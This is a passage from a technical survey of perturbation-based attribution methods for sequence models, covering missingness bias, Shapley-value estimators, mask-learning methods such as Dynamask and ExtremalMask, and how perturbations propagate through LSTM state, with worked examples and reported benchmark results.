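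The most surprising result was that averaging over a language model's replacements regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did, even though it is meant to keep inputs realistic. Accuracy may be a poor measure of realism here. When a language model fills in most of a review, it can produce fluent text that expresses the wrong opinion, and a classifier that relies on this text will make mistakes even if the text resembles an ordinary review.

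### Training on masked inputs

If the problem is that models never see incomplete inputs, one remedy is to train on them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example that kept the label but only 5% to 50% of the words. The resulting models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs, and the choice of replacement made little difference. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

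Feng and colleagues also trained a model on shortened inputs, but they trained it to make low-confidence predictions on them instead of predicting the original label. After this training, the average length of a shortened question rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

Training on masked inputs does not avoid the problem with predictable words. Given an incomplete text, a model that learned Hase and colleagues' task perfectly would output the probability of each label given the remaining words. This probability averages over everything the missing words could have been, so a word that the rest of the text implies would again score near zero. The score would at least describe the model's own behaviour, because the model would have learned to make predictions without the word. But this model would differ from one trained in the ordinary way, so retraining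 does not help someone who must explain a system already in use.

More recent work tries to correct the outputs without retraining. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how blacking out pixels biases the analysis of image classifiers, and their term "missingness bias" has become the name of the problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan on which a classifier correctly detects a tumour. Masking parts of the scan away from the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour remains visible. They measure the bias across a dataset by comparing how often the model predicts each class:

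$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. The bias is zero when masking leaves these shares unchanged.

Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and transforms its logits $z$ into $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input, and they recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked inputs. MCal needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for systems whose internals the analyst can't see. They tested it on medical images, medical records and exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They report that it consistently reduced the bias and often matched or beat remedies that take more computation, such as retraining.

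This suggests that much of the bias is a consistent shift towards certain classes, which a simple correction can reverse. However, MCal can't recover information that the network failed to extract, because it applies the same correction to any two masked inputs with the same logits. The measure also counts a shift towards the most common class as bias, even though that shift may be reasonable when masking has removed most of the evidence.

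### True to the model or true to the data

Behind these remedies is a disagreement about whether a score should ever depend on inputs that don't occur. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, argues that it should not. Its clearest example is a series with two readings in which the second is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$. Two models forecast the next value:

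$$f_1(x) = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The bracketed term in $f_3$ is always zero on real data, so the two models make identical forecasts. They differ only on inputs that break the relation between the readings.

When $\beta = \gamma = \delta = 1$, the first model is $x_2$ and the second is $2x_2 - x_1$. Both output 2 when both readings are 2. Replacing $x_1$ with zero leaves the first model's output at 2 but raises the second's to 4, so $x_1$ scores 0 in the first model and −2 in the second. Replacing only $x_2$ with zero gives it scores of 2 and 4. Gradient × input gives the same four scores because both models are linear. Occluding $x_1$ evaluates the models at (0, 2), a pair of readings that never occurs. The gradient is taken at the real input, but it also measures the effect of changing one reading while the other stays fixed.

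The preprint's experiments show the same pattern. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, which average over many combinations of removals, gave $x_1$ scores of 0.20 and 0.11 under $f_3$, and both gave it 0.00 under $f_1$. Four gradient methods gave it between 0.20 and 0.25 under $f_3$ and 0.00 under $f_1$. These were raw gradients, integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients for time series, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

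The preprint counts every nonzero score under $f_3$ as an error. It requires that two models with the same behaviour on real data receive the same scores, and that an input score zero if it tells us nothing more about the forecast once we know the other inputs. The first condition has a good justification, which is close to Hase and colleagues' concern about starting weights. Suppose an analyst trains a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ by gradient descent on data where the two readings are always equal. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes, and the data determine only their sum. Whether training ends at $f_1$, with weights 0 and 1, or at $f_3$, with weights −1 and 2, depends entirely on the random starting weights.

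On the other interpretation, the nonzero scores are correct. The second model does read $x_1$ and subtract it, and a score that describes the program's computation should reflect this. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature's true value from the value entered into the program, which leads to the same conclusion because an analyst can enter any pair of numbers. The difference between the models also matters if the relation between the readings fails. If a faulty sensor gives 3 instead of 2 for the second reading, $f_1$ forecasts 3 and $f_3$ forecasts 4, a difference that an analyst could anticipate from the scores for $x_1$.

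The preprint's conditions also have a drawback, which a third model, $g(x) = \beta\delta x_1$, illustrates. The model $g$ does not use $x_2$, and $f_1$ does not use $x_1$, but they make the same forecasts on real data. The first condition therefore requires the same scores for both models, even though they use different inputs. The second condition requires both readings to score zero, because each determines the other exactly and so adds nothing once the other is known. Yet the preprint treats $x_2$ as a direct influence on the forecast. This is the most extreme form of the "hot air balloons" problem, in which the forecast depends on the readings but no reading receives any credit.

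Methods that draw replacements from a learned model of the missing input can also miss real effects. FIT and WinIT, two such methods for time series, assigned $x_1$ zero attribution under $f_3$, which was correct by the preprint's standard. They also assigned it zero under another model, $f_2(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, on data where random noise kept the two inputs from determining each other. This was wrong by either standard, because $x_1$ had its own effect on the model's output on real data.

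The choice of scores depends on what the analyst wants to know, as in Chen and colleagues' examples of loan applicants and genes. An analyst checking which inputs a program uses, or what would happen if a sensor failed, needs scores that differ between $f_1$, $f_3$ and $g$. If the aim is to study how the readings predict the next value, there is no reason to distinguish the three, but the analyst should expect lower scores for inputs that carry the same information.

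## Combining many perturbations

Removing one event at a time from the clipped model gave every event a score of 0, because events 1 and 3 can replace each other. Measuring what an event adds to every combination of the others and averaging the results fixes this. A coalition is the set of inputs left in place in one perturbed copy of the sequence. Methods that average over coalitions differ mainly in how much weight they give each coalition.

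### The Shapley value

Suppose an analyst starts with a sequence made entirely of baselines and restores the real inputs one at a time, crediting each with the change in output when it returns. The credits depend on the order. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For the unclipped model there are six orders:

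| Order of return | Credit to event 1 | Credit to event 2 | Credit to event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Event 1 contributes 2 if it is restored before event 2, and 1 if it is restored afterward, when the erasure is already in place. The erasure reduces the output by 1 in total, and averaging over the two orders assigns half of that loss to each event. Removing one event at a time assigned the whole loss to each.

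In the clipped model, restoring event 1 raises the output by 1 if event 3 is still missing, and by 0 otherwise. The same is true of event 3 when event 1 is missing, and restoring event 2 never changes the output. The Shapley values for the three events are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which distinguish the two events that can replace each other from the irrelevant one.

Many orders lead to the same comparison, and the usual formula groups them. If $N$ is the set of all $T$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when only the coalition $S$ stays in place, then

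$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T - |S| - 1)!}{T!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ return before input $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that these are the only scores with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores add up to the difference between the original output and the output for the baselines alone. Missingness means that an input that is already absent scores 0. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every coalition as before, that input's score can't fall. Integrated gradients also has local accuracy, although it moves all the inputs from their baselines together instead of one at a time. Occlusion has missingness and consistency but not local accuracy.

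The scores are unique only after the analyst has decided how to compute $v(S)$, so the choice of replacement matters as much as it did for single removals. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan et al., 2025) distinguishes three versions of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values applied to predictions. Baseline SHAP replaces missing inputs with fixed values, interventional SHAP draws them from the data without regard to the remaining inputs, and conditional SHAP draws them to fit the remaining inputs. For the forecaster that returns $x_2$ when the data always satisfy $x_2 = x_1$, the first two versions give all the credit to $x_2$. Conditional SHAP gives half to each reading, because either one determines the other. With conditional SHAP, averaging over coalitions therefore keeps predictable inputs from scoring zero, but it also credits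 $x_1$, which the model never uses.

Shapley values also cannot always distinguish redundant inputs from inputs whose effects add. A model that adds 0.5 for event 1 and 0.5 for event 3 would have the same Shapley values as the clipped model, so telling them apart requires a separate interaction score. If a document repeats a decisive fact ten times and any one copy is enough, each copy gets only a tenth of the fact's total score, and a minor detail that appears once may rank above all of them.

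The averaging also relies on inputs far from the training data. Every coalition size has the same total weight, so in a twenty-word sentence, a quarter of the weight in each word's score goes to comparisons that keep fewer than five other words.

### Sampling random orders

Twenty words can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, so analysts usually estimate the average from a sample. The simplest estimator draws a random order, restores the inputs in that order, records each change in output, and repeats. Each order of $T$ inputs gives one credit per input and takes $T - 1$ new model runs, since the outputs for the empty and full sequences are already known.

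If the credits of input $i$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$ across orders, the standard error of their average over $m$ orders is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Event 1's credit in the unclipped model is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so $\sigma_1 = 0.5$. A hundred orders give a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes four hundred. For a twenty-word sentence, a hundred orders require about 1,900 runs, compared with 20 for occlusion. Sampling more orders does not correct for a poor choice of baseline.

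Paired sampling follows each order with its reverse. If event 1 returns before event 2 in one order, it returns after event 2 in the other, so the two credits always average 1.5. A single pair gives the exact Shapley values for every event in both versions of the example, as it does whenever inputs interact only two at a time.

With larger interactions, the gain from pairing an order with its reverse varies. If the output is 1 when any of three words is present, the first word restored gets all the credit, and an order and its reverse give an estimate with half the variance of two independent orders. If the output is 1 only when at least two of the three words are present, the middle word gets all the credit. Reversing the order leaves the same word in the middle, so the second order adds no information.

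Stratified sampling fixes how often an input takes each position in the order. In both of these three-word models, it gives exact answers with one sample per position, because a word's credit depends only on its position. For event 1 in the unclipped model, the credit varies only in the middle position, and the variance is a third of that from independent sampling with the same number of credits. But the analyst must run a separate calculation for each input, at up to two runs per credit, while a complete order produces credits for all the inputs at about one run each.

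Another way to reduce computation for long sequences is to have fewer inputs to perturb. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), for instance, treats the oldest events as a single input.

### Fitting a linear model to the outputs

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores at once by regression. The analyst draws a set of coalitions, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function to the outputs:

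$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ stays in place and 0 if a baseline replaces it. The fit minimizes the squared error, with each coalition of size $k$ weighted by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{T - 1}{\binom{T}{k}\, k\, (T - k)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so $\phi_0$ must equal the output for the baselines, and the scores must add up to the original output minus $\phi_0$. Lundberg and Lee prove that fitting all $2^T$ coalitions with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values.

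In the three-event model, the six coalitions of one or two events each have a weight of 1/3. The scores 1.5, −0.5 and 1 predict two of the six outputs exactly and miss the other four by 0.5, which is the smallest squared error possible for scores that add up to 2. With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine inputs has a weight of 0.1, but a coalition of five has a weight of only 0.0014.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes two ways to apply these weights. One is to draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights and then fit an ordinary regression. The other is to keep or remove each input with a fair coin toss and use the weights in the regression. With a limited number of runs, the first is usually better for long inputs, because coin tosses almost always keep about half of the inputs, and those coalitions have the smallest weights.

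Regression can get more from each run than sampled orders can, because every run contributes to the estimates of all the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two on decision trees. Regression was much more accurate for a dense tree with 10 features and for a tree that used only 3 of 100 features, while sampled orders worked well for small or nearly linear models. The regression included a penalty that favours scores of zero, which suits a tree that ignores 97 features better than a sequence in which many words each matter a little.

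LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is an older method that also fits a linear function to perturbed copies, by minimizing

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \left[ v(z) - g(z) \right]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations, for example by limiting the number of words with nonzero scores. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb, so its scores generally lack local accuracy, consistency or both.

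Two extreme choices of $\pi_x$ show how much the weights matter, assuming that there is no penalty and the fit uses every coalition. If the weights fall off very steeply, the fit depends only on the original sequence and the copies with one input missing, and LIME returns the occlusion scores. In the clipped model these are all 0, so the redundancy problem is back. If all the weights are equal, LIME returns the Banzhaf values, an equal-weight alternative to Shapley values that comes from the study of voting power:

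$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{T-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal in both versions of the example. The equal-weight fit still has $\phi_0 = 0.25$ in the unclipped version, so it predicts 2.25 for a full sequence whose output is 2. Banzhaf values don't always add up to the right total either. If any one of three words is enough for an output of 1, each word's Banzhaf value is 1/4 and its Shapley value is 1/3. With ten such words, the values are 1/512 and 1/10, because a random coalition almost always contains another of these words. Heavily repeated evidence can therefore receive almost no attribution in an equal-weight average, although a single duplicate causes no difficulty.

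### When exact values are within reach

Sampling would be unnecessary if there were a fast way to calculate Shapley values exactly, and for some sequence models there is. Marzouk and colleagues study weighted automata, in which each symbol selects a matrix and the model multiplies the state by that matrix. The unclipped three-event model has this form. Its state is the pair $(h_t, 1)$, and each event multiplies it by

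$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - r_t & w_t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A shortcut exists because the update is linear in the state. Let $H_t^{(k)}$ be the sum of the states after $t$ steps over all coalitions that keep exactly $k$ of the first $t$ inputs. If $A_{x_t}$ is the matrix for the real input and $A_b$ is the one for the baseline, then

$$H_t^{(k)} = A_{x_t} H_{t-1}^{(k-1)} + A_b H_{t-1}^{(k)}.$$

The analyst can update the sum directly instead of following each coalition. For twenty inputs, this means computing 231 sums instead of following more than a million coalitions. To score one input, the analyst repeats the calculation once with that input always present and once with it always absent, then weights the differences between the results by coalition size.

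Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing baseline and interventional SHAP for weighted automata takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even when the data come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and determines the probabilities of the symbols. Conditional SHAP is harder to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for weighted automata when each symbol depends only on the one before it, but conditional SHAP is intractable in general when the data come from a hidden Markov model or the probabilities are taken directly from a finite dataset.

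Marzouk and colleagues prove that all three versions, including baseline SHAP, the simplest, are NP-hard or coNP-hard in the settings they cover for recurrent networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The shortcut fails because applying a ReLU to a sum of states can give a different result from applying it to each state and then adding. Clipping introduces the same kind of nonlinearity into the three-event model.

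A single Mamba recurrence over a fixed vocabulary would resemble a weighted automaton if it had no convolution and a linear output, since each token would then select the matrices that update the state. A complete Mamba model has nonlinear operations between its layers, so the polynomial-time result doesn't apply to it. The hardness proofs concern computing exact values in the worst case, so a particular short sequence may still be easy. Sampling can also estimate the values, although KernelSHAP's estimates have no formal guarantees.

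### Searching for a mask

Averages over coalitions become expensive for a patient's record with dozens of measurements an hour. An alternative is to search for one informative perturbation. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, do this with Dynamask, which fits a mask containing a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every feature $i$ at every time $t$. A value of 1 leaves the measurement as it is. Lower values blend it with an average of the same feature at nearby times:

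$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i}.$$

Their other options are a blur over time and an average of past values only. The method looks for the mask that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_a \left\lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a \right\rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} \left| m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i} \right|.$$

The error $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures how far the model's output moves from the original. The second term enforces sparsity. The analyst chooses a fraction $a$ of the inputs to highlight, and $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by that fraction of ones, so the penalty pushes the sorted mask values towards 0 and 1. The optional third term smooths the mask over time by penalizing jumps between neighbouring steps. Repeating the search for different values of $a$ gives the smallest fraction that keeps the error below a chosen threshold.

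Dynamask perturbs the input, but it finds its perturbations with gradients. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to one mask value is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_{t,i}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_{t,i}} \left( x_{t,i} - \mu_{t,i} \right),$$

if $\mu_{t,i}$ stays fixed as the mask changes. This is gradient × input with $\mu_{t,i}$ as the baseline, taken at the current perturbed sequence. The analyst therefore needs a model that permits differentiation, and not only its outputs. Unlike a single gradient, the search can leave a saturated region. In the clipped model all the derivatives are zero at the start, but the sparsity penalty lowers the mask until the state falls to 1, and from there the error term resists further removal.

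A mask of this kind can leave out events that affect the output, as the three-event model shows. In the clipped version, the smallest mask keeps either event 1 or event 3, and the choice between them is arbitrary. In the unclipped version, event 1 alone gives the original output of 2. The smallest mask therefore drops events 2 and 3, whose effects cancel, even though event 3 adds 1 in every coalition.

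Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on functions that sum the squares of a known set of inputs, taken from sequences with 50 features and 50 time steps. They varied the threshold for highlighting an input and measured the area under two curves. The area under the precision curve (AUP) reflects the share of highlighted inputs that are relevant, and the area under the recall curve (AUR) reflects the share of relevant inputs that are highlighted. Dynamask's AUR was 0.58 when few features mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did, while occlusion, integrated gradients and two other methods scored between 0.14 and 0.16. All the methods had an AUP of at least 0.99.

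This is weaker evidence for Dynamask than it appears. Occlusion had a perfect AUP because removing an unused input from these functions has no effect. Its recall was low because a sum of squares gives some relevant inputs much larger effects than others, so most relevant inputs fall below a high threshold. A mask with values close to 0 or 1 has higher recall because it discards those differences.

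Their second test used a hidden Markov model with two states and 200 time steps. The label's probability depended on the second of three features in one state and on the third in the other. They trained a gated recurrent network on 800 series and tried to identify the feature that mattered at each step. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) later repeated the experiment and attributed differences in the results to faults in Dynamask's original code.

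| Method | AUP, original | AUR, original | AUP, repeated | AUR, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| ExtremalMask | – | – | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Dynamask was by far the most precise method in the original results, but in the repetition, integrated gradients and occlusion were both more precise, and Dynamask's advantage was in recall. Citing this benchmark for or against gradients is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

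Another claimed advantage of masks is that they vary little over time. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found that masks for two patients varied less between time steps than other methods' scores did, and rose as organ failure approached. A smoothness penalty can produce low variation whatever the model does, so stability alone is poor evidence of accuracy.

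### Learning the replacements as well

ExtremalMask, the last method in the table, is Enguehard's own. His objection to Dynamask is that nearby values are a poor replacement when a series has long-range patterns. If a series has regular spikes, blurring one of them creates an irregularity that may change the prediction, although the spike itself carried no news. ExtremalMask therefore trains a small recurrent network, $\text{NN}$, to produce the replacements along with the mask:

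$$\tilde{x} = m \times x + (1 - m) \times \text{NN}(x).$$

It minimizes

$$\lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \text{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(\tilde{x})),$$

where the norms add up absolute values and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the change in the prediction. The second term prevents a shortcut in which $\text{NN}$ copies the input, the mask falls to zero everywhere, and the prediction stays the same. On the hidden Markov data, reducing $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1 lowered the AUR from 0.75 to 0.08, as one would expect if the network was copying. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 lowered the AUP from 0.89 to 0.30. An analyst with real data has no true answer against which to tune these settings.

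If the replacement recreates the missing spike, the spike also gets a low score by design, as "hot" in "hot air balloons" did under input marginalization.

Enguehard also tested ExtremalMask on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, using a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of data. Replacing the top-ranked 20% of measurements with each patient's average over time lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.015 for ExtremalMask and by less than 0.001 for every other method. Replacing them with zeros lowered it by 0.109 for ExtremalMask and by almost nothing for the others.

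Learning the replacement values contributed little to this result. When Enguehard fixed them at zero and fitted only the mask, the drops were 0.014 and 0.096, still far better than those of the other methods. He had normalized the data, so zero was the average over all patients. Dynamask uses averages from the same patient, and he suggests that these preserve much of the information because many measurements barely change over two days. If so, the choice of replacement values matters more than learning them. Enguehard also notes that a mask shows which measurements matter but not whether they raise or lower the predicted risk.

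*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) keeps the learned replacements but argues that earlier ones may be unrealistic or may fail to represent a different outcome. Its replacements move each series towards real examples of the opposite kind.

### Sufficient and necessary inputs

Dynamask and ExtremalMask search for inputs that are sufficient to preserve a prediction, but the prediction may not depend on those inputs. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrocardiogram recorded during a heart attack. A raised segment in some leads usually comes with a lowered segment in the opposite leads. Either pattern alone may preserve the model's diagnosis, but if the model relies mainly on the raised segment, the diagnosis changes only when that segment is masked.

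TimePNS works in two stages. The first stage trains a mask to preserve the prediction and separately learns a model of hidden factors that generate the series and influence one another over time. The second stage changes one hidden factor at a time, computes the effect on later factors, converts the result back into a series, and measures how much the probability of the original class falls. TimePNS then uses these drops to refine the mask.

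TimePNS was tested with Transformer classifiers on three synthetic datasets, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. It scored 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86, compared with 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83 for the best alternative on each dataset and 0.31, 0.14 and 0.22 for Dynamask. On one recording from an epilepsy dataset, TimePNS and an earlier method, TimeX, each selected half of the time steps, and either half alone preserved the prediction. Removing the half selected by TimePNS lowered the model's confidence by 0.740, compared with 0.001 for the half selected by TimeX.

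Like occlusion, the second stage changes factors one at a time, so it can miss factors that substitute for each other. Changing a factor also changes whatever follows from it in the learned model of the data, so the score partly reflects how the series behaves, as well as how the classifier uses its inputs.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, build the mask into the model from the start. An information bottleneck is a training objective that keeps what is useful for a prediction and discards the rest. If $X$ is the past, $Y$ is the future, $E$ is the explanation and $C$ is general context such as the daily cycle, the aim is to minimize

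$$-I(E; Y \mid C) + \beta\, I(X; E \mid C),$$

where $I$ measures shared information and $\beta$ sets the price of reading more of the past. Their forecaster, IB-Forecast, divides each series into short patches, removes the usual cycle, and opens or closes a gate for each patch. The forecast then uses only the open patches and the context. In practice they train it to reduce forecasting error while penalizing open gates, departures from a chosen budget and jumps over time.

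They compared its gates with other explanations of the same forecaster on two electricity transformer datasets and one weather dataset. Their score is the change in the forecast after removing the selected inputs, minus the change after keeping only those inputs. Both changes are scaled by the effect of removing all inputs.

| Method | Transformers, set 1 | Transformers, set 2 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
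| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion of patches | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Dynamask | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients both beat the fitted masks by a wide margin, although each mask had 500 optimization steps. This contradicts the ranking on intensive-care data, where ExtremalMask came first. The test may suit occlusion, since this forecaster reads only 14–20% of the patches and its architecture treats patches as units. The test also replaces removed values with the usual cycle, whereas Dynamask uses local averages to fit its masks.

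Using Zheng and colleagues' gates requires training a new model, so they don't help explain an existing one. They also don't account for every influence on the forecast. The network that sets the gates reads all the patches, so a patch behind a closed gate can still affect which other gates open, and the context includes an average level and scale that depend on the entire window.

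## How a perturbation travels through recurrent state

Sampling methods and masks treat the model as a function that turns a whole sequence into an output. A recurrent model computes that output one step at a time, so replacing an input first changes the state at one step, and each later step shrinks the difference, passes it on or adds to it. An occlusion score for an early input therefore includes the effects of these later steps. The scores also depend on whether an analyst perturbs the latest input, the stored state or the whole sequence.

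### How a difference spreads in an LSTM

Suppose an analyst runs an LSTM on a sequence, replaces input $j$, and runs it again. Let a prime mark each value from the perturbed run, and let $\Delta$ stand for the original value minus the perturbed one, as in an occlusion score. The cell states in the two runs are

$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad c'_t = f'_t c'_{t-1} + i'_t g'_t.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding and subtracting $f_t c'_{t-1}$, gives

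$$\Delta c_t = f_t\, \Delta c_{t-1} + \Delta f_t\, c'_{t-1} + \Delta(i_t g_t).$$

The first term is the difference from the previous step, scaled by the forget gate. The second comes from a change in the forget gate, which alters how much of the existing cell state the network keeps. The third is the change in what the network writes to the cell state. The equation is exact for a perturbation of any size, whereas gradient methods replace these finite changes with derivatives and multiply the derivatives across steps.

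The two runs are identical before step $j$, so the first term is zero at that step and the other two give the immediate effect of the replacement. After step $j$ the inputs are the same again, but the gates can still differ, because the network computes them from the previous hidden state as well as the current input:

$$\Delta f_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b) - \sigma(W x_t + U h'_{t-1} + b).$$

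Here $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1.

A removed word can therefore change what the network keeps of other words. Suppose the cell state is 4 with a certain word and 3 without it, and the forget gate at the next step is 0.9 with the word and 0.5 without it. If the network writes the same new content in both runs, the difference after that step is

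$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 2.1.$$

Only 0.9 of this comes from what the word added to the cell state. The other 1.2 is content from earlier words that the network would have discarded if the word had been missing. An occlusion score combines the two, and there is no unique way to separate them. Applying the gate change to the original state of 4 gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4$, which splits the same total into 0.5 and 1.6.

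The second term also shows how a poor baseline can inflate a score. If a zero vector closes the forget gate, replacing a word with it erases everything stored before that word, and the word's score includes the effect of losing that content.

In the three-event model, the fraction erased depends only on the current event, so later events can only scale a difference. Removing event 1 shifts the three states by 2, 1 and 1, because event 2 halves the difference and event 3 leaves it unchanged. Removing event 2 raises the fraction kept from 0.5 to 1, so the second term is $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$, and this difference persists through event 3. Removing both events makes the perturbed state before event 2 zero, so the second term vanishes and the joint score differs from the sum of the separate scores.

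A single Mamba layer behaves similarly. Once the recurrence has passed the replaced input and the few neighbours that the short convolution reaches, the layer only scales the difference. An LSTM can keep creating new differences until the end of the sequence, as the full sum shows:

$$\Delta c_T = \sum_{t=j}^{T} \left( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k \right) \left[ \Delta f_t\, c'_{t-1} + \Delta(i_t g_t) \right].$$

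If every forget gate is 0.9, only 0.5% of the initial difference survives fifty steps, compared with 61% if every gate is 0.99. But the sum also has a term for each later step, so an early word can still affect the output after its own contribution has faded. While the gate between the cell state and the hidden state is closed, a difference in the cell state does not affect the predictions, but it can affect them many steps later when the gate opens.

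### Three ways to treat the hidden state

Bento and colleagues discuss three ways to apply KernelSHAP, a regression method for estimating Shapley values, to a recurrent model. The first freezes the hidden state and perturbs only the features of the latest input. The second treats the hidden state as one more feature and perturbs it along with the latest input. The third, which they chose for TimeSHAP, perturbs inputs anywhere in the sequence and lets the model recompute its state.

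In the unclipped three-event model, the state before event 3 is 1, and the three treatments give these scores:

| Treatment | Event 1 | Event 2 | State before event 3 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the state | – | – | – | 1 |
| Treat the state as a feature | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Perturb the whole sequence | 1.5 | −0.5 | – | 1 |

Freezing the state explains only half of the output of 2, because the other half is already part of the starting point. Treating the state as a feature accounts for the whole output, but it doesn't show that event 1 wrote 2 to the state and event 2 erased half of it. The analyst also has to choose a baseline for the state, and the network may never reach a vector of zeros or averages on real data.

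Event 3 scores 1 under all three treatments only because its effect doesn't depend on the state. If the model clips its output at 1, freezing the state gives event 3 a score of 0, since the stored 1 already reaches that limit. The second treatment splits the credit equally between the state and event 3, and the third splits it equally between events 1 and 3. Freezing the state can therefore give the latest input no credit when earlier inputs have already supplied the same evidence.

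Freezing the state still measures what the latest input added, given everything the model had already stored, but it can't identify which events led to the prediction. Bento and colleagues mention an earlier study of deaths in intensive care that used frozen states to explain a recurrent network.

### Scores for events, features and cells

TimeSHAP arranges a sequence as a grid with one column for each event and one row for each feature. It removes an event by replacing its column with the features' average values in the training data, and removes a feature by setting its row to that feature's average. It then fits KernelSHAP's weighted linear model to the resulting outputs.

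Removing every event produces the same grid as removing every feature, so the event scores and the feature scores have the same total. In the unclipped three-event model, the feature scores are 2.5 for the amounts written and −0.5 for the fractions erased. They add up to 2, as the event scores do.

TimeSHAP can also score a cell, which is one feature of one event. A grid with 60 events and 10 features has 600 cells, too many to score separately, so the method groups cells. It treats events and features whose scores exceed a threshold as important, and it scores a cell separately only if both its event and its feature are important. The other cells of each important event form one group, and so do the other cells of each important feature. The oldest events form another group, and all remaining cells form the last one. With two important events and three important features, this leaves 13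 scores instead of 600.

The shortcut assumes that important cells belong to events and features that are important overall. If one feature of an event raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by the same amount, the event may score close to zero, and TimeSHAP would not score the two cells separately.

Long sequences need a further shortcut, called pruning, which combines old events into a single input. TimeSHAP divides the sequence into an older and a newer part, at first with only the latest event in the newer part. If $v$ is the output when only the named part stays in place, the older part's exact Shapley value is

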